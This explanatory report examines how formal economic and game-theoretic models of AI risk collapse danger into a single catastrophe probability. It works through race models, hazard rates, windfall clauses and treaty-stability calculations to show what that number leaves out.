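# What a single catastrophe probability leaves out of models of AI risk

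## What a catastrophe probability does in a formal model

A formal model of AI risk is a small set of equations about how companies, governments or a single imagined planner weigh the benefits of advanced AI against the chance that it ends in disaster. Economists, philosophers and AI safety researchers have been building such models for more than a decade to study questions such as whether competition makes developers careless, or how long a government should hold back a dangerous system. Many of these models represent all of the danger with a single number, the catastrophe probability, which is the chance that one defined disaster happens. In public debate, people use a looser version called "p(doom)", which *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an Axios news explainer from September 2026, describes as shorthand for a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.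 Experts mostly have in mind a catastrophe in which people turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it.

Two policies with the same catastrophe probability can differ in how much people could lose, who would lose it, and whether anyone could repair the damage. Modellers usually leave these differences out on purpose.

### Why modellers simplify

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes two ways of simplifying. A modeller can leave out whatever seems irrelevant, as when an astronomer records a planet's position over time and ignores everything else about it. On one common account, such a description is incomplete but not false. A modeller can also assume something false because the truth is too hard to calculate with, as when a physicist assumes that an ice rink has no friction. Extremely simplified models that keep only a few causes are called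 toy models. They usually predict badly, and people build them for other reasons, such as seeing how one mechanism works when nothing else interferes.

A model that represents safety with a single number may omit who gets hurt, and it distorts disasters by counting every one as a total loss. Neither simplification is a fault in itself. Assuming a frictionless rink is reasonable because a slightly rough rink behaves almost like a perfectly smooth one, and a physicist can check this by putting the friction back. A model of AI risk can be checked the same way, by adding the missing feature and seeing whether the conclusion still holds. Sometimes it does not, because some systems behave quite differently at the simplified extreme than they do near it.

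### The basic template

In the template, a developer, or a planner who decides on everyone's behalf, chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, and disaster happens with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 and disaster is worth 0. Raising *s* must also use up something, usually time or money, since otherwise everyone would choose *s* = 1.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used this set-up in a 2013 model of a race between AI developers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adopted it from their model, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) still uses it, for a race between two countries.

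### Expected utility

To say which safety level is best, a modeller needs a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and the usual rule is to maximise expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is, or how strongly someone prefers it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability given that act:

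EU(act) = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome given the act) × (utility of the outcome)

The basic template has only two outcomes, so the sum is *s* × 1 + (1 − *s*) × 0, which equals *s*. If safety required no sacrifice, the best act would therefore be the one with the lowest catastrophe probability. On this scale, raising *s* from 0.8 to 0.9 is worth any sacrifice smaller than a tenth of the gap in value between catastrophe and success.

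The choice of 1 and 0 is arbitrary but harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that multiplying all utilities by a positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, never changes which act comes out best. Someone who values success at 500 and disaster at −300 can add 300 to both and divide by 800 to get 1 and 0. The same method works for any two outcomes of unequal value.

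With three outcomes, ranking them is no longer enough to determine the best choice. The encyclopedia gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 percent. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry without an umbrella has 10, and carrying the umbrella has 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 2, 8 and 4, the ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it. On a scale where getting wet is 0 and staying dry without an umbrella is 1, the utility of carrying it has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, which is below the break-even point of 0.4.

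The probability of total loss also can't rank AI policies by itself when one of them could end in partial disaster. Suppose one policy carries a 10 percent chance of total loss and no other risk. Another carries a 5 percent chance of total loss and a 20 percent chance of partial loss. If total loss has a utility of 0 and no loss has a utility of 1, the first policy has an expected utility of 0.90. The second has 0.75 + 0.20*u*, where *u* is the utility of the world after the partial loss. If *u* is 0.9, the second policy is better, at 0.93. If *u* is 0.5, it is worse, at 0.85. Each policy's chance of total loss is the same for either value of *u*, so somebody has to decide what *u* is before the policies can be ranked.

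### Nash equilibrium

Expected utility is enough for a lone planner. When several developers compete, the best choice for each depends on what the others do, so modellers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own choice. In *The Nash equilibrium*, Holt and Roth (2004) test for this by asking whether any player would want to reconsider if all the players announced their choices at the same moment.

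In a simple example of the template, two developers race, and each chooses to be careful, with *s* = 0.9, or hasty, with *s* = 0.7. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of finishing first. If only one is hasty, it has an 80 percent chance. A developer's utility is 1 if it finishes first and its system is safe, and 0 otherwise. A hasty developer facing a careful one therefore has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The table gives the expected utility of the developer named in each row.

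| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Hasty | 0.56 | 0.35 |

Each company does better by being hasty, whatever its rival does, so the only equilibrium is for both to be hasty. Each then has an expected payoff of 0.35, and the catastrophe probability is 30 percent. If both were careful, each would expect 0.45, and the probability would be 10 percent. This is a version of the Prisoners' Dilemma, which began as an experiment at the Rand Corporation in January 1950. Real players often do better than the theory implies, and Holt and Roth report that people have cooperated at least to some degree in innumerable experiments. An equilibrium is therefore better evidence of the incentives than of what any two companies will do.

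### The hazard rate

So far the disaster either happens at launch or never happens. Many dangers last for months or years, and for these modellers use a hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time given that it has not happened yet. Adding the hazard rate up over a period gives the cumulative hazard, written *H*. The catastrophe probability for the period is then

*P* = 1 − *e*^(−*H*)

where *e* is the constant 2.718… that appears wherever something grows or shrinks in proportion to its size. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives a convenient example. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to a cumulative hazard of 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and 1 − *e*^(−0.12) is about 0.11, a probability of about 11 percent.

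The answer is below 12 percent because the later months matter only if the world has survived the earlier ones. Multiplying the twelve monthly chances of survival, 0.99 × 0.99 and so on, gives 0.886, so the probability of catastrophe is 11.4 percent. Dividing the year into ever shorter intervals lowers this to the 11.3 percent that the formula gives. People often confuse *H* and *P* because they are nearly equal when the danger is small, but they diverge over longer periods. Ten years at 1 percent a month give a cumulative hazard of 1.2, which is greater than 1 and so can't be a probability, and a catastrophe probability of about 70 percent.

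Any constant hazard rate above zero makes disaster certain eventually. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) points out that lasting survival is possible only if the cumulative hazard stays finite. The hazard rate must generally fall towards zero for this to happen. If the first year adds 0.12 to the cumulative hazard and each later year adds half as much as the one before, the total over all time is 0.24, and the chance that disaster ever happens is about 21 percent.

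*P* depends only on the total hazard, so it contains no information about timing. A monthly risk of 1 percent for one year and a monthly risk of half a percent for two years both give a *P* of about 11 percent.

### Four things the template merges

Severity is how much value is lost if the disaster happens. An AI system that shuts down a country's power grid for a month and one that kills everybody would both be failures of safety, but only the second should be assigned the value 0. Public estimates of p(doom) are ambiguous in the same way. According to Axios, some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

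Recoverability is whether people can repair the harm, or withdraw the technology, afterwards. A hospital can switch off a diagnostic program that makes mistakes, but nobody can recall an engineered virus once it has spread. Recoverability is separate from severity, since a country may rebuild after a terrible war, while a much smaller harm may be permanent. Some definitions of catastrophe include only permanent harm. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) follows the philosopher Toby Ord in counting as existential only extinction or an "unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive". This definition gives a modeller a clear meaning for 0, but it also means that a catastrophe that kills millions and allows recovery counts as a success worth 1.

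Incidence is who suffers the loss. A chatbot that leaks its maker's trade secrets harms one company, whereas an AI system that escapes human control could harm people who had no part in building it. Suppose the numbers in the small race above stay the same, but when the winner's system fails, only the winner suffers and the rival collects the prize. Haste is still the better choice for each developer. But each now expects 0.5 whether both are hasty or both are careful, because one of them always gets the prize. The race therefore no longer lowers the developers' expected payoffs, even though the winner's system fails just as often as before.

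The fourth distinction is between removing a danger and postponing it. Engineers who find and fix a flaw in a system before launch remove some danger. If the company only delays the launch, the flaw remains, although fixing and delaying look alike over a short enough period.

### A worked example: two safety programmes

Suppose launching an AI system carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and its developer can afford one of two safety programmes. Programme A cuts the risk to 10 percent, and the launch goes ahead at once. Programme B postpones the launch by ten years and leaves the risk at 20 percent. For now, assume the launch is the only source of danger.

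| | Catastrophe probability over the next ten years | Catastrophe probability over all time |
|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| Programme B | 0 percent | 20 percent |

Both columns are correct. An official who has to report on the coming decade would choose B, and someone who cares about the whole future would choose A, so a catastrophe probability without a stated period is not enough to rank the two programmes. B could also be worth choosing because it gives everyone alive today ten more years without the danger. The delay itself would not lower the launch risk, but if researchers used those years to bring it below 10 percent, B would be safer than A over all time as well.

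The example relies on a distinction that EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A state risk is a danger that lasts as long as a given level of technology does. A transition risk, also called a step risk, is a danger that comes from advancing to a new level. The Forum's example of a state risk is an asteroid strike, since an asteroid of a given size is more likely to have struck by 2030 than by 2029 unless someone deflects it. For transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner, in slides from January 2025, suggest work at a frontier virology laboratory, or building an AI whose impact is unknown but immediate. If each such experiment has a fixed risk of its own, the chance of catastrophe depends on whether the experiment is run, not on when.

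The launch in the example is a pure transition risk, and adding state risk can change the comparison in either direction. Suppose first that the world already faces another danger of 1 percent a year, which a successful launch would end. Waiting ten years then adds a cumulative hazard of 0.1, which raises the catastrophe probability under B from 20 to about 28 percent, while A stays at 10. Now suppose instead that the waiting years are safe but the new system remains dangerous, at 1 percent a year forever. Catastrophe is then certain in the end under both programmes, so the all-time probability is 100 percent for each. The expected time until catastrophe is also the same. A system with a hazard of 1 percent a year lasts 100 years on average, so the expected time is 0.9 × 100 = 90 years under A and 10 + 0.8 × 100 = 90 years under B.

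## The 2013 race model in which safety is one number

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published the race model behind the basic template in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), an eight-page technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A journal version followed in *AI and Society* in 2016. All the danger in the model is transition risk, which a team takes on by completing the first powerful AI.

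The race has *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, which stands for its skill, money and other advantages. Capabilities are independent, and every value from 0 to a maximum μ is equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level *s*. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first AI, and the catastrophe probability is 1 minus that team's safety level.

Safety's only disadvantage is that it sets a team back in the race, so a team with no rivals would choose *s* = 1. For teams with rivals, the incentive to cut safety depends on μ. Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, the average gap between two teams is more than 3, so dropping precautions rarely changes who wins. If μ is 0.1, a team can overtake any equally careful rival by lowering its safety level by 0.1.

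A team's utility is 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team's utility is 1 − *e*, where *e*, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, ranges from 0 to 1. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who builds a safe AI, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. Only the winner can cause a disaster, but every team suffers equally from it, whereas in some other models the losers escape. In the model, all disasters are equally severe and nobody recovers from them.

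### When no team knows how capable it is

Armstrong and colleagues begin with the case in which no team knows its own capability or any other team's. They thought this was close to the real situation of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

In equilibrium all these teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. To find *s*, suppose one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε.

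The cut changes who wins only if the team would otherwise have lost to a rival less than ε ahead. With one rival, this has probability ε/μ, because the rival's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ. With more rivals, any of the *n* − 1 could be just ahead, but overtaking that team wins the race only if all the others are further behind, which has probability 1/(*n* − 1). The total probability is therefore still ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the expected gain from the cut is ε × *se*/μ.

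The cut also makes the team's AI less likely to be safe, by ε, in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Those cases have probability 1/*n*, so the expected loss is ε/*n*.

If the gain and the loss were unequal, the team could do better by changing its safety level. In equilibrium they must therefore be equal:

*se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*)

If μ is at least *en*, all teams choose full safety. Otherwise the catastrophe probability is 1 − μ/(*en*).

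With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses *s* = 0.5, and the catastrophe probability is 50 percent. Each team's expected utility is 0.25, but it would be 0.5 if both chose full safety. With four teams, the catastrophe probability rises to 75 percent. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many teams there are, but the expected loss from the cut is smaller with more rivals, because the team is less likely to win and its safety level matters only if it does.

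### Why more information can raise the risk

Suppose next that each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A team with capability *x* then chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), or 1 if that is smaller. No team is more careful than it would have been without the information, and most are less careful, even though weak teams take more risks than strong ones and the strongest team always wins. When weak teams cut their safety levels, their scores move closer to those of strong teams. With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 1, the possible scores span a range of only 0.5, compared with 1 when no team knows any team's capability. A small cut in safety therefore raises a team's chance of winning by more, so even strong teams have a reason to make one.

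If capabilities are public, the leader's choice of safety level depends on the gap Δ between the two best teams. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the runner-up must lower its own to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected utility of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or full safety if the gap is at least *e*. For example, a leader who is 0.1 ahead of a rival with *e* = 1 chooses a safety level of 0.1, which makes disaster 90 percent likely.

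Armstrong and colleagues average these choices over all possible capabilities. Their formulas give the following catastrophe probabilities for two teams.

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 4, *e* = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Private information becomes much safer than public information as μ grows. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. For large μ, the probability that every team is weak shrinks in proportion to 1/μ^*n*. In a public race, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, and the probability of such a close race shrinks only in proportion to 1/μ. When enmity and μ are both low,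 public information can be safer than private information, as in the last row.

Extra teams can also make a race with private information safer. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the catastrophe probability from 2.1 to 0.5 percent, because five teams are unlikely to all be weak. With μ = 1, the same change raises the probability from 56 to 72 percent.

The danger of public information depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a two-player version of the model. If the players' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

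*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂))

where *e* is the constant 2.718… and not enmity, and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. When *m* is 0, each player wins half the time whatever its score. When *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time. The 2013 model is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite and the smallest lead always wins.

Luck improves safety most in a close public race. Because a slight lead no longer settles the outcome, both players have less reason to cut safety to gain one. In a private race, much of the danger comes from players who know they are weak, and a little luck changes their choices less. In one example with high enmity, public information is more dangerous than private information only if *m* is above about 6. Ignorance remains at least as safe as private information for any *m*.

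Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical cases. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. The case fits the model's prediction that a player who privately believes it is behind will take more risks. But the paper uses one case for each combination of private or public information and a small or large gap, so the cases show how the model could apply but don't test it.

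### If the disaster leaves something behind

The models so far give every disaster a utility of 0. The next calculation, which is original to this report, changes only that assumption. A disaster now leaves every team with a value *v* between 0 and 1. A team's own success is still worth 1 and a rival's success 1 − *e*. No team knows anyone's capability.

The gain from a small cut in safety is the same as before. A team that wins expects *s* + (1 − *s*)*v*, and a team that loses expects *s*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *s*)*v*. The difference is still *se*, because the value left by a disaster is the same whoever causes it. The loss from the cut is smaller, however. Exchanging a success for a disaster now loses 1 − *v* instead of 1, so the expected loss is ε(1 − *v*)/*n*. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

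*s* = μ(1 − *v*)/(*en*)

or full safety if the right-hand side is at least 1.

With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 1 again, raising *v* from 0 to 0.5 lowers the equilibrium safety level from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the catastrophe probability from 50 to 75 percent. For an outsider who values any team's success at 1 and the world after a disaster at *v*, the expected loss is the catastrophe probability times 1 − *v*, which falls from 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. Someone ranking the two situations by catastrophe probability would prefer the one with *v* = 0, where disasters are total, even though its expected loss is a third higher.

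A milder disaster makes teams less careful, which multiplies the expected number of disasters by 1.5, but it also halves the harm each one does. The probability of disaster therefore rises while the expected loss falls. The reduction in harm doesn't always outweigh the increase in disasters, as the same calculation with lower enmity shows.

| Value left after a disaster | Catastrophe probability, *e* = 1 | Expected loss, *e* = 1 | Catastrophe probability, *e* = 0.5 | Expected loss, *e* = 0.5 |
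|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 0.47 | 25% | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.375 | 50% | 0.25 |

With *e* = 0.5, the fear of total disaster makes both teams fully safe. If the disaster is milder, they take less care, and the expected loss rises from zero to 0.25. In general, making the disaster slightly milder by increasing *v* lowers the expected loss if the equilibrium safety level is below one half, and raises it if the level is between one half and 1. This is because teams with high safety levels reduce them enough to outweigh the milder harm, while teams with low levels have little safety left to give up.

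In the example with *e* = 1, a team values a rival's success at 0, the same as losing everything. If a disaster leaves a value of 0.5, the team would rather see its rival's AI fail than succeed. Armstrong and colleagues mention teams that hate each other this much but leave them out of their model. Rescaling the utilities so that disaster is again worth 0 and a team's own success 1 changes an enmity of *e* to *e*/(1 − *v*), which is 2 in this case. Making the disaster milder therefore has the same effect on safety as making the teams hate each other more.

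Making disaster less than total can also remove the teams' interest in an agreement. When disaster is total, a pact to choose full safety would double each team's expected utility from 0.25 to 0.5. Now suppose disaster leaves each team with 0.5. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser, so before anyone knows who will win, it is worth 0.5 on average, the same as a disaster. Each team therefore expects 0.5 with or without the pact and has no reason to sign, although the outsider would still gain 0.375 from it.

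The probability and the expected loss can move in opposite directions even without extreme enmity. With four teams, *e* = 0.5 and μ = 1, the probability rises from 50 to 75 percent and the expected loss falls from 0.5 to 0.375, the same figures as for two teams with *e* = 1. None of the four teams would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, although at *v* = 0.5 they are indifferent between the two.

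A more important assumption is that a rival's success keeps the same value when the disaster becomes milder. If enmity is instead a fixed share of the gap between success and disaster, a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*(1 − *v*). This only rescales the utilities, so the teams behave as they did before. With two teams and *e* = 1, the catastrophe probability stays at 50 percent and the expected loss falls to 0.25. To predict how developers would respond to a milder disaster, a modeller has to know how they compare it with losing the race, which can't be learned from a catastrophe probability.

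### Sharing the prize

If enmity makes a race dangerous, one remedy is to make losing less painful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* extends the 2013 model with a promise by every firm to give a large share of any enormous AI profits to good causes. A losing firm then benefits from the winner's donations, and the winner keeps less for itself. If firms pledge a share τ (tau) of the prize, the clause multiplies their enmity by

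(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*)

where *d* is 0 if a firm values the donations as much as winning the prize itself, and 1 if it considers them as bad as a disaster. Pledging half the prize with *d* = 0.2 reduces enmity by about 44 percent. If firms pledge all of it, they no longer gain anything by winning, and they choose full safety. With two firms, *e* = 0.5, μ = 2 and public capabilities, this lowers the catastrophe probability from about 23 percent to zero, and the firms themselves are better off as long as *d* is no more than about 0.4. They would still have to trust a winner, who might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings, to keep the promise.

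A windfall clause and a milder disaster have opposite effects on effective enmity. If a disaster left a value of *v*, even a pledge of the whole prize would produce full safety only if firms valued the donations above *v*. But a disaster can be total for developers without being total for society. In the paper's example, an AI wrecks critical infrastructure and governments respond by banning the technology. Society eventually recovers, but every firm loses the whole prize. Firms would then be as careful as the original model predicts, and only the outsider's estimate of the loss would be lower.

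### Speed and safety from the same budget

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds two features that the 2013 model lacks, a budget for each team to divide and a date by which it finishes. Its firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of finishing first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of "doom" and delays AGI.

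Their model agrees with the 2013 result that more competitors usually mean more danger. If the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom. Gan, who also studies how the number of labs affects a race, places the two models in the same line of research.

Polborn, one of the three authors, had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) assumes that every player uses its own version of a risky technology and that the least careful player determines the risk for all of them. A single developer would be safest, but two competitors are more reckless than three or more. With more rivals, a slightly stronger technology is less likely to decide who wins, while its user still bears the full risk of catastrophe. In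 the 2013 model, a team's carelessness matters only if it wins, so more rivals make it less cautious. Polborn's equilibrium condition implies that two is the worst number only if the players value victory less than they fear catastrophe. If they value victory more, three players can be more reckless than two.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical market size, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for the firms, but they race anyway. In an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that doom would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part, so if others are racing, the firm may as well try to win.

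An example with numbers that are not from the paper shows how this can happen. Suppose each firm values having no AGI at 0, winning with a safe AGI at 10, a rival's safe AGI at 0, and doom at −20. If the probability of doom is 40 percent, the winner expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. A firm that stays out while a rival builds AGI with the same risk expects −8. Both would be better off if nobody built it, but a firm that expects its rival to go ahead does better by competing.

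Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the probability of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical size. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because the firms spend more on safety as well as on speed. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A firm that could credibly promise to go slowly would also help, since its rivals should respond by slowing down. A cautious public project could have a similar effect.

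Doom in this model is still a single event with a single probability, and it harms every firm whichever one causes it. But it must be worse than having no AGI, since otherwise the expected value of AGI could never be negative. In the 2013 model, disaster is worth 0 and no outcome is worth less, so no team ever expects a negative utility. The conclusion can therefore change with how much worse doom is than the present, even if its probability stays the same. If doom in the example were worth −10 instead of −20, the winner would expect 6 − 4 = 2, and achieving AGI would be worthwhile at the same 40 percent risk. But the firms might not keep the risk at 40 percent. With less to fear, they could move resources from safety to speed, as the teams in the partial-loss calculation become less careful.

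## The argument that one number is enough, from models of two rival states

Defenders of the single number can reply that it already includes severity. If someone considers a small chance of total loss exactly as bad as a larger chance of partial loss, a model can use the small chance in place of the larger one without changing that person's decisions. Aarne and Petrie (2025) use this argument in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* to defend a simple model of two rival powers.

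### An agreement policed by chips

Their report is about AI chips with a built-in processor that can prove what the chip has computed or block forbidden uses. Two powers could use such chips to police an agreement on safe AI development. The model tests whether either power would gain by secretly breaking the agreement. When the other power finds out, it abandons the agreement too, and the two race.

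Keeping the agreement has a utility of 1. Winning the race safely has a utility of *U*, which is more than 1. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both have a utility of 0. If *p* is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and *w* is the probability that the power that broke the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe, breaking it is worth

*U* × (1 − *p*) × *w*

The agreement is stable if this is less than 1. Aarne and Petrie suggest *U* = 1.5 and *p* = 0.1 as reasonable values. With these values, a power gains by cheating only if *w* is above 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74. Quick detection would keep *w* closer to one half, so they conclude that such an agreement could last. But if *U* is 2, the limit on *w* falls to 0.56.

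If catastrophe is likely enough, even a power that is certain to win has no reason to cheat. Setting *w* to 1 shows that this happens when *p* is above 1 − 1/*U*. The report gives the threshold as 1/*U*, which doesn't follow from its inequality. With *U* = 4 and *p* = 0.3, for example, *p* is above 1/*U*, but a power with a 90 percent chance of winning would expect 4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 2.52 from cheating. The mistake doesn't affect the figure of 0.74.

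Aarne and Petrie admit that counting defeat as equal to catastrophe is unrealistic, since states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If defeat has a utility of *d*, breaking the agreement has an expected utility of (1 − *p*)(*wU* + (1 − *w*)*d*). Raising *d* from 0 to 0.5 lowers the limit on *w* from 0.74 to 0.61. A power with a two-thirds chance of winning would then break the agreement, whereas it would have kept it at *d* = 0.

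They are less worried about treating victory and catastrophe as all-or-nothing. They argue that, because the model uses expected values, any richer set of outcomes can be replaced by some single probability of a very good or catastrophic outcome without changing the conclusions.

### How to convert many outcomes into one probability

The argument can be stated exactly for one evaluator with fixed utilities. Each outcome has a share of the maximum loss:

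share = (utility of the best outcome − utility of this outcome) / (utility of the best outcome − utility of the worst)

The share is 0 for the best outcome and 1 for the worst. Multiplying each outcome's probability by its share and adding up the results gives the equivalent catastrophe probability, written *q*:

*q* = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome) × (share of the maximum loss)

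Suppose one AI system has a 10 percent chance of causing total loss, and another has a 25 percent chance of a failure that destroys 40 percent of all value. The second system's *q* is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10, the same as the first's, so the evaluator considers the two systems equally bad.

This works because the expected utility of any mixture of outcomes equals the utility of the best outcome minus *q* times the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes. Once the evaluator has fixed these two outcomes, expected utility depends only on *q*, and a lower *q* is always better.

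The conversion also fits the way decision theorists define utility. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok second and Amsterdam least. If a guaranteed trip to Bangkok is exactly as attractive as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, and its share of the maximum loss is 1/4. In the same way, a failure destroys 40 percent of value if the evaluator would accept up to a 40 percent risk of total loss to avoid it, even if the failure doesn't kill 40 percent of people or shrink the economy by 40 percent.

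John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences satisfy four conditions has utilities of this kind. Philosophers dispute two of the conditions. One is continuity, which requires that for any outcome between the best and the worst, some gamble between those two is exactly as good. Someone violates it if they would not accept even the smallest risk of extinction to avoid a lesser disaster. The encyclopedia points out that people will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though they often say they would never risk their lives for $10.

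The other disputed condition, independence, requires people to ignore whatever two gambles have in common when choosing between them. Many people violate it with gambles like those devised by the economist Maurice Allais. They prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33 percent chance of $2,500, a 66 percent chance of $2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 33 percent chance of $2,500 to a 34 percent chance of $2,400. If $2,500 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that $2,400 has a utility above 33/34, and the second implies that its utility is below 33/34. No utility fits both preferences, so these people have no equivalent catastrophe probability.

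### Different evaluators, different numbers

Even people who satisfy every condition can get different values of *q* from the same forecast. If someone thinks the partial failure would destroy only 5 percent of value, a 25 percent chance of it counts as a 0.25 × 0.05 = 1.25 percent chance of total loss. This person considers the system that risks total loss eight times as bad as the other one. If a company published only a figure of 10 percent for each system, nobody could tell from those figures that one system should have a much lower number on this person's view.

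Health economists run into this problem when they measure how bad an illness is. In the standard gamble, they ask people what risk of death they would accept for a chance of full health. *What utility scores do mental health service users, healthcare professionals and members…* (Flood, Barlow and colleagues, 2018) reports an online survey that used this method for mental illness. On average, mental health service users considered severe depression as bad as a 50 percent risk of death, compared with 36 percent for members of the public and 30 percent for health professionals. The survey included only 105 people across the three groups, and the difference between groups was borderline statistically significant. The choice of method made a clearer difference, because when the same people rated depression from 0 to 10, the implied losses were 70, 64 and 67 percent.

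Averaging two people's numbers doesn't settle their disagreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, utilities of this kind can't be compared between people without further assumptions, because a gap that matters enormously to one person may matter little to another. Averaging 10 and 1.25 percent assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to both evaluators, which can't be inferred from their choices between gambles.

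The implications of a given probability of doom for a race also depend on how bad doom would be. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares building superintelligence with a mutual pause, which it values at 0. If doom is *k* times as bad as winning is good, a pause can be an equilibrium once the probability of doom is above 1/(1 + *k*). This threshold is 10 percent if *k* is 9 and 1 percent if *k* is 99, so two governments that both put the probability at 5 percent could disagree about whether to stop if they assume different values of *k*. The threshold would be 50 percent if winning were as good as doom is bad. One commenter objected that this might be the case, since the winner could use the resources of the reachable universe for its own purposes.

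### Why *q* is not a forecast

An equivalent catastrophe probability can be high even when no catastrophe is possible. In Aarne and Petrie's game with *U* = 1.5, keeping the agreement carries no risk but is worth only two thirds as much as victory, the best outcome, so its *q* is 33 percent.

Suppose defeat is worth 0.5 and a power that cheats has a 60 percent chance of winning if the race doesn't end in catastrophe. Breaking the agreement then has a *q* of 34 percent, of which 10 points come from catastrophe and 24 from defeat. Comparing 34 with 33 gives the right decision, to keep the agreement. But nobody could estimate either number by counting accidents or asking engineers how often AI systems fail.

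A modeller also cannot put the 34 percent into the original formula as *p*, because that formula already includes the chance of defeat. No value of *p* works if *U* and *w* stay the same, because cheating is worth 0.99 here and the original formula gives at most 0.9, even with no risk of catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie are right that a single probability exists, but it has to replace *w* as well as *p*.

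Aarne and Petrie's evidence for *p* = 0.1 shows how easily the two kinds of number get mixed up. They start with a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave at least a 5 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. They raise this to 10 percent partly because the respondents probably left out smaller catastrophes, such as a war between great powers. For someone who considers such a war half as bad as extinction, a 10 percent chance of war would add only 5 percentage points to *q*.

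Repeated risks cause another problem. Suppose companies launch 20 systems one after another, each with a 25 percent chance of a failure that destroys 40 percent of value. If each launch counts as a 10 percent chance of total loss, the combined probability is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 percent. That is correct if every failure destroys 40 percent of the remaining value. But if governments ban the technology after the first failure, the series can destroy at most 40 percent of value, and *q* for the whole series is about 40 percent.

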